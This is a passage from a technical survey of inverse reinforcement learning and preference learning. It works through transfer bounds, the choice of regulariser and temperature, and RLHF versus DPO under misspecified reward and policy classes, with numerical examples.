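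A small error in one environment confines the learned reward to a thin layer around the true reward and its shaped versions. A second environment gives another layer, and the learned reward must lie in both. If the layers cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small. If they are nearly parallel, it extends a long way, and rewards far from the true one fit both experts. When both experts fall short by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the learned reward, the regularised loss in *any* environment that meets the regularity conditions is at most

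$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\bar\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\bar\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the constants from Lemma 3.6. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is 2 at a right angle, 132 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree. In the two-state example, the sine of $\theta_2$ is at most of order $\beta$. Both the error and the squared sine then shrink like $\beta^2$, so the bound does not fall as $\beta$ goes to zero.

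The other constants can make the bound very large. For Shannon entropy, they include a factor of $e^{2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))}$, where $R$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The factor is about 500 million when $R=\tau$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing environments than for predicting a loss.

With a single expert, a reward still transfers to similar environments. The loss is then at most

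$$\frac{2}{\bar\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the reward class and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. This angle is small when the transition probabilities are close. Better data reduce only the first term.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert result on a six-by-six grid, where wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. A stronger wind made the two environments differ more, increased $\theta_2$ and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. The reward also transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid in which the four actions had swapped directions. They suggest using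 a smaller reward class to reduce the large number of demonstrations needed, but that could bring back the realizability error.

### Choosing the environments

If the learner can choose where to watch the expert, it can avoid near-duplicates. Villin and colleagues consider a fixed set of environments and rewards that are linear in known features. For each environment, they compute how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly in each direction. If the policy does not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the reward in that direction.

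Their algorithm first cycles through all environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the reward directions where the data are still weak. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the worst regularised loss over the available environments is of order $d_\star d_U/(nm)$, up to logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that these environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ compares the noise in the expert's features with the information they carry. The guarantee requires that the initial cycling take at most half the rounds and that $m$ not be too large. The number of environments affects only the length of this initial phase. In a new environment, the bound has another term for directions that none of the available environments reveals. A better set of environments can reduce that term, but more demonstrations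 cannot.

In one experiment with 100 random mazes, a variant of active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The guarantee does not cover this variant because it skips the initial phase. The full algorithm caught up with the variant after about 60 demonstrations. The variant often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal and so wandered at random. From this, the learner inferred that all the reachable cells were equally good.

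Another experiment used ten environments, some more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 for the variant, 0.136 for the full algorithm and 0.196 for cycling. When all ten environments were about equally different, cycling did almost as well as the other two, with losses of 0.029 for the variant, 0.029 for the full algorithm and 0.032 for cycling.

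All of this assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward. Villin and colleagues relax this by letting the expert be optimal for a nearby reward, the same one in every environment. This adds the error term mentioned earlier for the expert's suboptimality, which no number of demonstrations removes. If only the temperature is wrong, the term is small, since it grows with the square of the relative mismatch.

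The person with the wrong discount factor does not fit this relaxation. The learner needs a reward of 0.83 to explain the choices when the large prize comes a day later, and 1.5 when both prizes come at once. Demonstrations in both situations would therefore produce a positive value realizability error, showing that the learner's model is wrong, but demonstrations in only one would not.

The square-root bound does not assume that the expert is rational, so a wrong model of the expert does not invalidate it by itself. The trouble starts when someone uses the inferred reward for a different problem. Each failure breaks a condition of the bound:

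| Failure | Condition of the square-root bound that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Small average error on the training data | The error is the expert's shortfall against the best policy for the learned reward |
| Heavy-tailed reward errors | The learned reward has a regularised optimum with finite value |
| Wrong discount factor, reward reused elsewhere | The final policy solves the same regularised problem as the inference |
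| Compatible reward without a regulariser | The penalty is strongly convex, and the final policy is optimal with that penalty |
| New dynamics | The transition probabilities are the same in inference and in use |

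## What the regulariser contributes and what it costs

A higher temperature increases the denominator of the square-root bound, but it does not necessarily give a better guarantee, because the value realizability error also depends on the temperature. The regularised objective rewards randomness more at higher temperatures, so an expert who acts almost deterministically falls further short of the objective's maximum.

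### Choosing the temperature

Take a single state with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The class contains this reward alone, and the expert always picks the better action. The highest regularised value is $\tau\log(1+e^{1/\tau})$ and the expert gets 1, so

$$\varepsilon_{\text{val}}=\tau\log(1+e^{1/\tau})-1=\tau\log(1+e^{-1/\tau}).$$

The learned reward is exactly right here, and all the error comes from the entropy bonus. With one state and $R=1$, the bound is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}/(2\tau)}$.

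| $\tau$ | Constant $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$ | Error | Bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.0000045 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 cuts the constant to a third, but it multiplies the error by about 70,000.

With an entropy regulariser, the smaller constant from a higher temperature never helps by itself. The error is $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the expert to the learner, so dividing it by $\tau$ leaves only the divergence. A higher temperature improves the bound only if it brings the learner's policy closer to the expert's. Suppose the expert is optimal for the same reward at $\tau=0.5$ and picks the better action 88% of the time. A learner that uses $\tau=0.5$ matches this expert exactly. At $\tau=1$, the bound is 0.18 and the learner earns 0.15 less than the expert.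 At $\tau=0.1$, the bound is 0.64, although the learner earns 0.12 more than the expert.

Many reward classes, including the one Renard and colleagues use, are convex and contain the zero reward. For these classes, lowering the temperature never makes the best fit worse, because scaling the reward and temperature by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the class contains $r/2$ whenever it contains $r$. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect on the available policies as doubling the range of the weights.

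A high temperature does protect against sampling and optimisation error. Widen the class in the example to all rewards that give $w$ to the better action and 0 to the other, with $0\le w\le1$. The best member is still $w=1$, but a learner that stops early returns a smaller $w$. If this leaves the expert another 0.001 short, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-1/\tau})+\frac{0.001}{2\tau}}.$$

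The bound on the gap is 0.22 at $\tau=0.01$, where the actual gap is 0.095, and 0.40 at $\tau=1$, where the actual gap is 0.27. The bound reaches its minimum of 0.063 near $\tau=0.145$, where the actual gap is 0.008. The best temperature thus depends on how much error remains after learning, which the designer usually knows only roughly. The earlier conversion from regularised to true value led to a similar compromise.

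### Shannon and Tsallis entropy

Regularisers also differ in how they treat bad actions. Under Shannon entropy, the probability of an action falls exponentially as its value drops below that of the best action. The Tsallis entropy of order one half corresponds to the penalty $-2\tau\big(\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)}-1\big)$, and its optimal policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\Big(\frac{\tau}{x_s-Q(s,a)}\Big)^2,$$

where the number $x_s$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Here the probability of a bad action falls only with the inverse square. In the two-action problem at $\tau=0.1$, the Shannon learner picks the worse action 0.005% of the time and the Tsallis learner 0.8%.

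This makes Tsallis entropy a poor choice for copying a deterministic expert. The gap at $\tau=0.1$ is 0.008 instead of 0.00005. The square-root bound also worsens, from 0.005 to 0.43, partly because the strong convexity constant in the 1-norm is $\tau/(2|\mathcal A|)$ instead of $\tau$.

For inferring a reward that has to work elsewhere, the comparison usually goes the other way. An expert who sometimes takes inferior actions reveals how bad they are, whereas one who never takes them reveals only that they are worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour quantify this with lower limits on the probability of any action under an optimal policy. If rewards have absolute value at most $R$ and $H_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, the limits are

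$$\frac{e^{-2RH_\gamma/\tau}}{|\mathcal A|^{1+H_\gamma}}\ \text{(Shannon)},\qquad \frac{1}{\big(2R/\tau+3\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}\big)^2H_\gamma^2}\ \text{(Tsallis)}.$$

With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=\tau$, they are about $10^{-12}$ and 0.00026.

These limits determine the constants in the two-expert transfer theorem, which bounds the regularised loss in any new environment by a multiple of the experts' error $\hat\varepsilon$. Let $\nu_{\min}$ be the lowest frequency with which any policy visits any state, $D$ the diameter of the reward class and $\theta_2$ the angle between the two environments. The loss is at most

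$$\frac{2H_\gamma^2D|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|^{2+H_\gamma}e^{2RH_\gamma/\tau}}{\nu_{\min}^2\,\tau\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

for Shannon entropy and

$$\frac{4\sqrt2\,H_\gamma^5D|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|^2\big(2R/\tau+3\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}\big)^3}{\nu_{\min}^2\,\tau\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

for Tsallis entropy, provided that $\tau<D$. The first constant grows exponentially with the effective horizon and the second with its fifth power. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=\tau$, the Shannon constant is about 700,000 times the Tsallis constant. With the same actions and rewards but an effective horizon below about 4, the Shannon constant is the smaller one.

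Both constants shrink as the temperature rises, but a designer cannot simply choose a high temperature. The theorem assumes that the experts are optimal for the regularised objective, so the regulariser and its temperature describe how the experts behave. Assuming Tsallis entropy in the analysis does not make a nearly deterministic expert try more actions. The constants are also worst-case sufficient conditions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when one can improve them.

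### When a KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual KL penalty on language models is too weak when the data come from the reference policy and rarely contain some responses. As with heavy-tailed errors, the trouble comes from rare responses with high learned rewards. Their remedy uses the $\chi^2$-divergence,

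$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{C(\pi)-1}{2},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient from the squared-error bounds. Penalising this divergence therefore penalises the very factor by which reward errors can grow between the data and the policy.

To see the effect, let a one-step learner maximise $J(\hat r,\pi)-\tau C(\pi)$ for a fitted reward with squared error $\varepsilon_2$. The three-part split from the coverage argument gives, for any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

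$$J(r^\star,\pi_c)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}+\tau C(\pi_c)+\Big[\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon_2}-\tau C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket is at most $\varepsilon_2/(4\tau)$, however badly the data cover $\hat\pi$. Hence

$$J(r^\star,\pi_c)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}+\tau C(\pi_c)+\frac{\varepsilon_2}{4\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is too large, the learner stays too close to the reference policy and the second term dominates. If $\tau$ is too small, the learner exploits errors in the reward and the third term dominates. The best choice, $\tau=\frac12\sqrt{\varepsilon_2/C(\pi_c)}$, gives $2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}$. With $\varepsilon_2=0.0001$ and $C(\pi_c)=25$ this is 0.1, the same as for the pessimistic learner described earlier, which had to search over all plausible rewards.

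The main theorem of Huang and colleagues has the same three terms up to constants. They assume that the class contains the true reward, so their $\varepsilon_2$ is only sampling error, but the derivation above also holds when the class does not contain it. The best $\tau$ depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, and they have no method for choosing $\tau$ from data. If one sets $\tau$ without knowing the coverage, the bound grows with $C(\pi_c)$ instead of its square root.

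The algorithm combines the $\chi^2$ penalty with a KL penalty of equal weight. It must recover each response's reward from the policy, which is impossible if the response's probability is exactly zero, as can happen with the $\chi^2$ penalty alone. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, using both penalties ensures that no response becomes more than $1+R/\tau$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{R/\tau}$. For $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the earlier example with a safe and a harmful reply, the learner with both penalties at $\tau=0.1$ gives the harmful reply 4.4% of the time instead of 60%.

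Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives A half the time, B and C with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and D otherwise. There are two possible rewards. Both assign 0.5 to A, but one assigns 1 to B and the other assigns 1 to C, and each assigns 0 to the remaining responses. If the first is the true reward and $n=1000$, there is a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, and then the learner may pick the wrong reward. No method can reliably find B in this case, but a good one should still do about as well as always giving A.

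At $\tau=0.05$ the KL learner gives C 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with A. With the combined penalty, the learner gives C 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. Raising the temperature helps the KL learner up to a point, because the wrong reward then affects its policy less, but it also spreads probability to D. Even at its best temperature, about 0.145, the KL learner loses 0.03. In a more elaborate construction in the paper, KL fails at every temperature.

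In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise text, and a stronger model judged its summaries against a baseline. They compared their algorithm with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons under an implicit KL penalty. At a common penalty weight of 0.05 and after one pass through the data, their algorithm beat the baseline 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. At a weight of 0.005, their algorithm won 50.6% of the time and DPO 14.7%. After four passes at that weight, their algorithm won 51.6% of the time and DPO 0.5%.

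The stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can favour good responses. Suppose the best response has probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference policy and its learned reward of 1 is correct, while all other responses have reward 0. At $\tau=0.1$, the KL learner gives the best response about 2% of the time, while the learner with both penalties gives it at most 0.0011% of the time.

With weight $\tau$, the $\chi^2$ and KL penalties are both $\tau$-strongly convex in the 1-norm. They grow at different rates far from the reference policy, but the strong convexity constant $\eta$ does not reflect this difference because it describes only their minimum curvature.

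### Penalising distance from a prior cost

A convex penalty can also apply to the reward itself, as in Ho and Ermon's formula. The penalty's curvature helps the learner choose between rewards that explain the expert equally well, and makes the learned reward unique and stable. It does not keep the policy close to the expert.

Junca and Leiva start from a prior guess $\hat c$ of the expert's cost function and solve

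$$\min_c\Big[\alpha\|c-\hat c\|_2^2+J(c,\pi_E)-\min_\pi J(c,\pi)\Big],$$

where $c$ can be any cost with entries between −1 and 1. The last two terms are the expert's suboptimality under $c$, without an entropy bonus. The weight $\alpha$ expresses how much the user trusts the prior relative to the demonstrations. The method also returns an apprentice policy $\pi_A$ that is optimal for the learned cost.

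The squared distance is strongly convex, so exactly one cost solves the problem. If the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure changes by $d$ in the Euclidean norm, the learned cost changes by at most $d/(2\alpha)$. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the cost looks like:

$$c=\hat c+\frac{\mu^{\pi_A}-\mu^{\pi_E}}{2\alpha},$$

unless an entry reaches its limit. The method raises the cost of whatever the apprentice does more often than the expert.

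Suppose the prior assigns cost 0 to action A and cost 1 to action B in a single state, but the expert always plays B. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the learned cost is 0.5 for both actions, and the apprentice plays A with probability $\alpha$. A new policy trained on the learned cost can settle on either action. If B's true cost is lower by 1, a policy that settles on A loses 1 at every step. A constant prior is even less helpful, because the learned cost then equals the prior whatever the expert does.

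A heavy penalty gives a guarantee of a different kind. No entry of the two occupancy measures can differ by more than 1, so the learned cost is within $1/(2\alpha)$ of the prior everywhere. By the linear bound, the apprentice's true normalised cost exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2\,\|\hat c-c^\star\|_\infty+\frac1\alpha,$$

where $c^\star$ is the true cost. For large $\alpha$ this guarantee depends only on the accuracy of the prior, and the demonstrations hardly matter.

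The penalty also costs computation. Junca and Leiva solve the problem with stochastic mirror descent, a gradient method that works from sampled transitions. To bring the expected duality gap (the most that the two players could still gain, in total, by changing their choices) below $\epsilon$, their theorem asks for a number of iterations of order

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\alpha^2|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|^2}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

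Once the first term dominates, a tenfold heavier penalty requires a hundred times as many iterations.

The method was tested on a shop that restocks up to 15 units. The true ordering cost is 3 per unit, the holding cost is 0.5 and the selling price is 15. The expert behaves as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so keeps too little stock. With a prior of 4, 2 and 14 for these three values and $\alpha=0.1$, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

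Junca and Leiva then used the true cost as the prior and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5. As expected with a perfect prior, the learned cost moved closer to the truth as $\alpha$ rose. The apprentice had lower true costs than the expert throughout, and its performance barely changed with $\alpha$. In a separate test with an optimal expert and $\alpha=0.1$, they added errors of up to 100% to the prior, and the learned cost moved away from the truth as the errors grew.

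A grid-world experiment used a more realistic prior that marked only half the obstacles and half the goals. Moderate penalties produced a cost map closer to the true one, while the apprentice at $\alpha=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.005$ behaved much as it did without a penalty. Too large a penalty suppressed costs that the prior had left out. The learned cost settled faster at $\alpha=0.1$ than at smaller weights, but the duality gap shrank more slowly, as the theorem predicts. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose $\alpha$.

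### From policy error to reward error

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a general stability result for a game that has an entropy bonus on the policy and a penalty $\psi$ on the reward. For any policy $\pi$, let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the reward player's best response, and let $\bar r$ be the reward at the saddle point. If $\psi$ is $m$-strongly convex, their dual contraction theorem states that

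$$\|\hat r(\pi)-\bar r\|\ \le\ \frac1m\,\|\mu^\pi-\mu^{\pi_E}\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm on rewards. (They use unnormalised occupancy measures over a fixed number of steps.) A policy that nearly matches the expert thus yields a reward near $\bar r$. The square-root bound goes in the opposite direction, from an error under the learned reward to a distance between policies. Moreover, $\bar r$ is the solution of the penalised game and need not be close to the true reward.

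The proof also assumes that the saddle-point policy $\bar\pi$ matches the expert exactly. The reward player's optimality condition is $\nabla\psi(\bar r)=\mu^{\pi_E}-\mu^{\bar\pi}$. If the two policies match, the gradient is zero and $\bar r$ is the reward with the smallest penalty, regardless of the demonstrations. In general they do not match, and the same argument then bounds the reward error by the distance from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$ rather than from $\pi$ to the expert.

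Li and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They prove that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict expert text token by token, solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem. The proof assumes that the reward penalty has no curvature, so the contraction theorem does not cover the reward they extract from a fine-tuned model. This reward is the difference in log-probability between the fine-tuned model and a checkpoint from halfway through its training. Further training on it produced models that won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned originals, across four base models and three benchmarks. When the checkpoint's log-probability was not subtracted, the resulting models won 40% to 51%, because every extra token then lowers the total reward and the model learns to stop early.

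A two-action problem shows how a reward penalty moves the policy. The true rewards are 1 and 0, and the expert, which is optimal at $\tau=0.5$, picks the better action 88.1% of the time. The class contains every reward, so the value realizability error is zero and the learner copies the expert when there is no penalty. With $\psi(r)=\frac m2\|r\|_2^2$ and $m=1$, the learned rewards differ by only 0.39 and the learner picks the better action 68.6% of the time. The expert's shortfall under the learned reward is 0.052, the square-root bound is 0.23 and the actual gap is 0.195. Reducing $m$ to 0.1 raises the learner's frequency to 84%, but it also makes the limit on how far the reward can move ten times as large.

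## Reward models and direct policy training when the class is wrong

With language models, one can fit the policy directly to people's comparisons of responses, without a reward model. This method can also have error from a class that is too small, because the policy class limits which rewards the learner can express. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether the reward class or the policy class fits better.

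### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward to people's comparisons. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that, for a prompt $x$, people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The learner chooses the reward in its class that makes the recorded choices most likely, then trains a policy on it with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$.

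As before, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. If $Z(x)$ is the sum of these terms over all responses, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward with $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the policy's implicit reward, and adjusts the policy to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Each policy class therefore defines a class of implicit rewards, and DPO has a realizability error if the true reward is not in that class.

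Both methods usually treat a whole response as a single action. No steps follow it, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the earlier bounds becomes 1.

The length of the response still matters, because KL divergences add up over its tokens. Suppose two policies' next-token probabilities have a KL divergence of 0.01 at every step, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in value to 0.07 for a one-token response and 0.71 for a 100-token response.

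### A constant term for RLHF

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare the two methods for rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies that are log-linear in $d_P$ features. A policy is log-linear if the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant per prompt. They assume that the sup-norm reward error of the class is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$.

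They bound the gap in true reward to the best policy. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{app}},\qquad\quad \text{DPO:}\quad \frac{d_P}{\tau n}+\min\big\{2\varepsilon_{\text{app}},\ \mathcal O\big(\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\|\,\pi^\star)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the regularised optimum for the true reward and $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is its best log-linear approximation. Both bounds also contain a bias from the KL penalty. This bias is at most $\tau$ times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

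The term $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the same linear bound as before, and more data cannot reduce it. With 100 features, $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}=0.05$ and all constants set to one, the RLHF bound falls from 0.2 at 10,000 comparisons to 0.11 at a million, but never below 0.1. In the DPO bound, both terms can shrink as data grows. If $\tau$ decreases as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the sampling term falls from 0.1 to 0.01 between the same two sample sizes, and the class term falls in proportion to $\tau$ as long as the KL divergence stays bounded.

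Nika and colleagues state this last condition explicitly, and it is a strong one. As $\tau$ falls, $\pi^\star$ concentrates on the best response, but a class that is too small contains no policy that does the same. Suppose that two responses have true rewards 1 and 0 but identical features, so every policy in the class chooses each with probability 1/2. With a uniform reference policy, $\tau$ times the KL divergence between this policy and $\pi^\star$ is 0.12 at $\tau=1$, 0.43 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\tau=0.01$. It approaches 0.5, the expected reward lost by choosing at random instead of always choosing the better response.

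The term is zero if the policy class contains $\pi^\star$, as this part of the analysis assumes. But the analysis also limits the size of the policy's weights, and the weights that $\pi^\star$ needs grow as $1/\tau$. Once $\tau$ is low enough, even a class with the right features no longer contains $\pi^\star$.

The constant in the RLHF bound needs a condition too. The loss is at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ for a policy trained on the *nearest* reward in the class. Maximum likelihood instead picks the reward that best predicts the comparisons in the data. Take one prompt with three responses and a class of rewards $c+w\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the only feature:

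| Response | $\varphi$ | Reference probability | True reward | Nearest reward | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4995 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4995 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| C | 1 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The nearest reward has $w=-0.3$ and is off by 0.05 on each response. The data are comparisons between responses that the reference policy generates, so nearly all of them are between A and B. B is better by 0.07 and its feature is larger by 0.1, which on its own would give $w=0.7$. The rare comparisons with C pull the estimate down, but with unlimited data it is still 0.42, which makes C look best. (Comparisons do not determine $c$, so the table sets it to match A.)

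At $\tau=0.05$, the policy trained on this reward gives C 74% of the time. Its regularised gap is 0.48, although $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 0.1. Training on the nearest reward would leave a gap of 0.024. A bound for maximum likelihood therefore needs a coverage factor on the misfit, as the squared-error bounds do.

### Four combinations of right and wrong classes

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, measure the error of the reward that the method actually learns. Suppose the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward in the reward class. The regularised gap of RLHF is then at most

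$$\max_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r^\star(y)-r^\star(y')\big)-\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big],$$

the largest mistake in the reward difference between two responses. This is 0.75 for the three responses above, so the bound holds there. If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, the bound is at most $2\varepsilon$. The same formula holds for DPO with its implicit reward. Both guarantees are linear in the error.

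Most of their analysis compares the two methods case by case, assuming unlimited data. The three responses can illustrate every case. In the table below, a "full" class contains every reward or policy. A "linear" class contains only the rewards $c+w\varphi$, or only the policies whose implicit rewards have this form.

| Reward class | Policy class | Regularised gap, RLHF | Regularised gap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
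| Full | Full | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Linear | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| Linear | Full | 0.48 | 0 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy in the policy class. DPO fits its implicit reward to the comparisons, nearly all of which are between A and B, and so arrives at $w=0.42$. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF is never worse than DPO in this case. In the third row the order reverses, because DPO can express the optimal policy and doesn't use the reward class, which is too small.

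In the last row, the reward class and the policy class express the same rewards, so RLHF and DPO perform equally well. If both classes are wrong and one is larger than the other, either method can perform better, regardless of which class is larger.

Online DPO can help by repeatedly drawing pairs of responses from the current policy and collecting new comparisons between them. With the linear policy class, the policy would give C more often as $w$ rose, and the new comparisons with C would push $w$ back down. Training settles at $w\approx0.07$, with a gap of 0.010. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF when the two classes are equally limited. They also construct a problem in which the reward class is right but the policy class is too small, and online DPO still loses to RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to the true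 one.

They argue that a policy model is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited, because a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy model writes one token at a time, so its next-token probabilities have to reflect how well each partial response is likely to turn out, which also depends on the reference policy.

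The same difference affects sampling error. In a two-token task whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token, a reward learner that searches for sparse rewards has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO cannot do better than order $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, $d/n$ is about a hundred times $k\log d/n$.

Shi and colleagues tested the cases on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. To weaken the learned reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. They compared RLHF with online DPO over three random seeds. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or both were.

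These results agree with the theory, but the comparison with a weak reward model does not isolate the effect of the model's class. That model learned from about 9,000 comparisons, so it also had sampling error, whereas online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for its own new responses.

### Imitation with a policy class that is too small

For learners that imitate an expert, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure the limits of the policy class by a policy-completeness error $\varepsilon_\Pi$. They consider how much a one-step change of action could improve the learner's current policy on the states the expert visits if every action were available, and subtract how much it could improve using only policies in the class. The error is the largest value of this difference over all current policies and all rewards in the reward class.

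This error can be zero even if the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Suppose the expert is a person who opens a door with the right hand, and the robot has only a left hand. If the door ends up in the same state either way and no reward in the reward class depends on which hand was used, the error is zero.

For a task of $H$ steps, misspecification lowers their algorithm's total reward by at most $H\varepsilon_\Pi$, or $\varepsilon_\Pi$ per step. The bound is linear in $\varepsilon_\Pi$, but $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is a long-run advantage and can itself be as large as $H$. More interaction with the environment does not reduce $\varepsilon_\Pi$.

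They also analyse a method that knows the transition probabilities and compares every pair of policies in a finite class. Its loss from misspecification, in normalised value, is at most three times the smallest 1-norm distance between the expert's occupancy measure and that of a policy in the class. The method is impractical because a million policies form about 500 billion pairs. An efficient method seems to need some condition on the class. They take a lower bound from Jia and colleagues which shows that, without such a condition, finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum can require a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which can be as large as $2^H$.

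The practical algorithm, GUITAR, starts its practice runs from chosen states instead of always from the beginning. Starting from the expert's states can waste effort if the learner cannot reach them. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR started from states visited by the best policy the robot could carry out, and it was the only interactive method to solve the maze. Those states were very good data that a user who does not yet have such a policy would lack.

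*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the requirement on the policy class with one on a value class, which must contain the expert's long-run values $Q^{\pi_E}$. These values can be much easier to represent than the policy, for example when the expert chooses between equally good actions in a complicated pattern.

Recorded demonstrations are then not enough. In one two-step problem, both actions in the starting state are worth 1 to the expert, who always goes left. Every action in the left-hand state earns 1, but only one of the two actions in the right-hand state does, and the value class contains two functions that differ on which one. The demonstrations never include the right-hand state, so they can't identify the correct function. A learner that chooses at random between equally valued actions goes right half the time and then picks the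 wrong action half the time, so its expected return is 1/4 below the expert's however many demonstrations it has.

Viano and colleagues prove that every offline method that derives its policy from the value class in this way has a loss of at least 1/4 in some problem. Because a learner could solve the small problem above by copying the expert's first action, they also construct a problem with many starting states. In that problem, any offline method needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ demonstrations to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, where $X$ is the number of states. For 10,000 states and a gap of 0.01, that is on the order of a million demonstrations, although the value class has only two members. Both results use optimal experts. Allowing suboptimal experts as well only adds more problems, so it cannot make the worst case easier.

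Learning can also be slow when the reward class is correct. Some two-step problems need on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ rounds of interaction even if the learner knows the reward exactly and can query the expert. The learner knows which states are good but still has to find out which first action leads to them.

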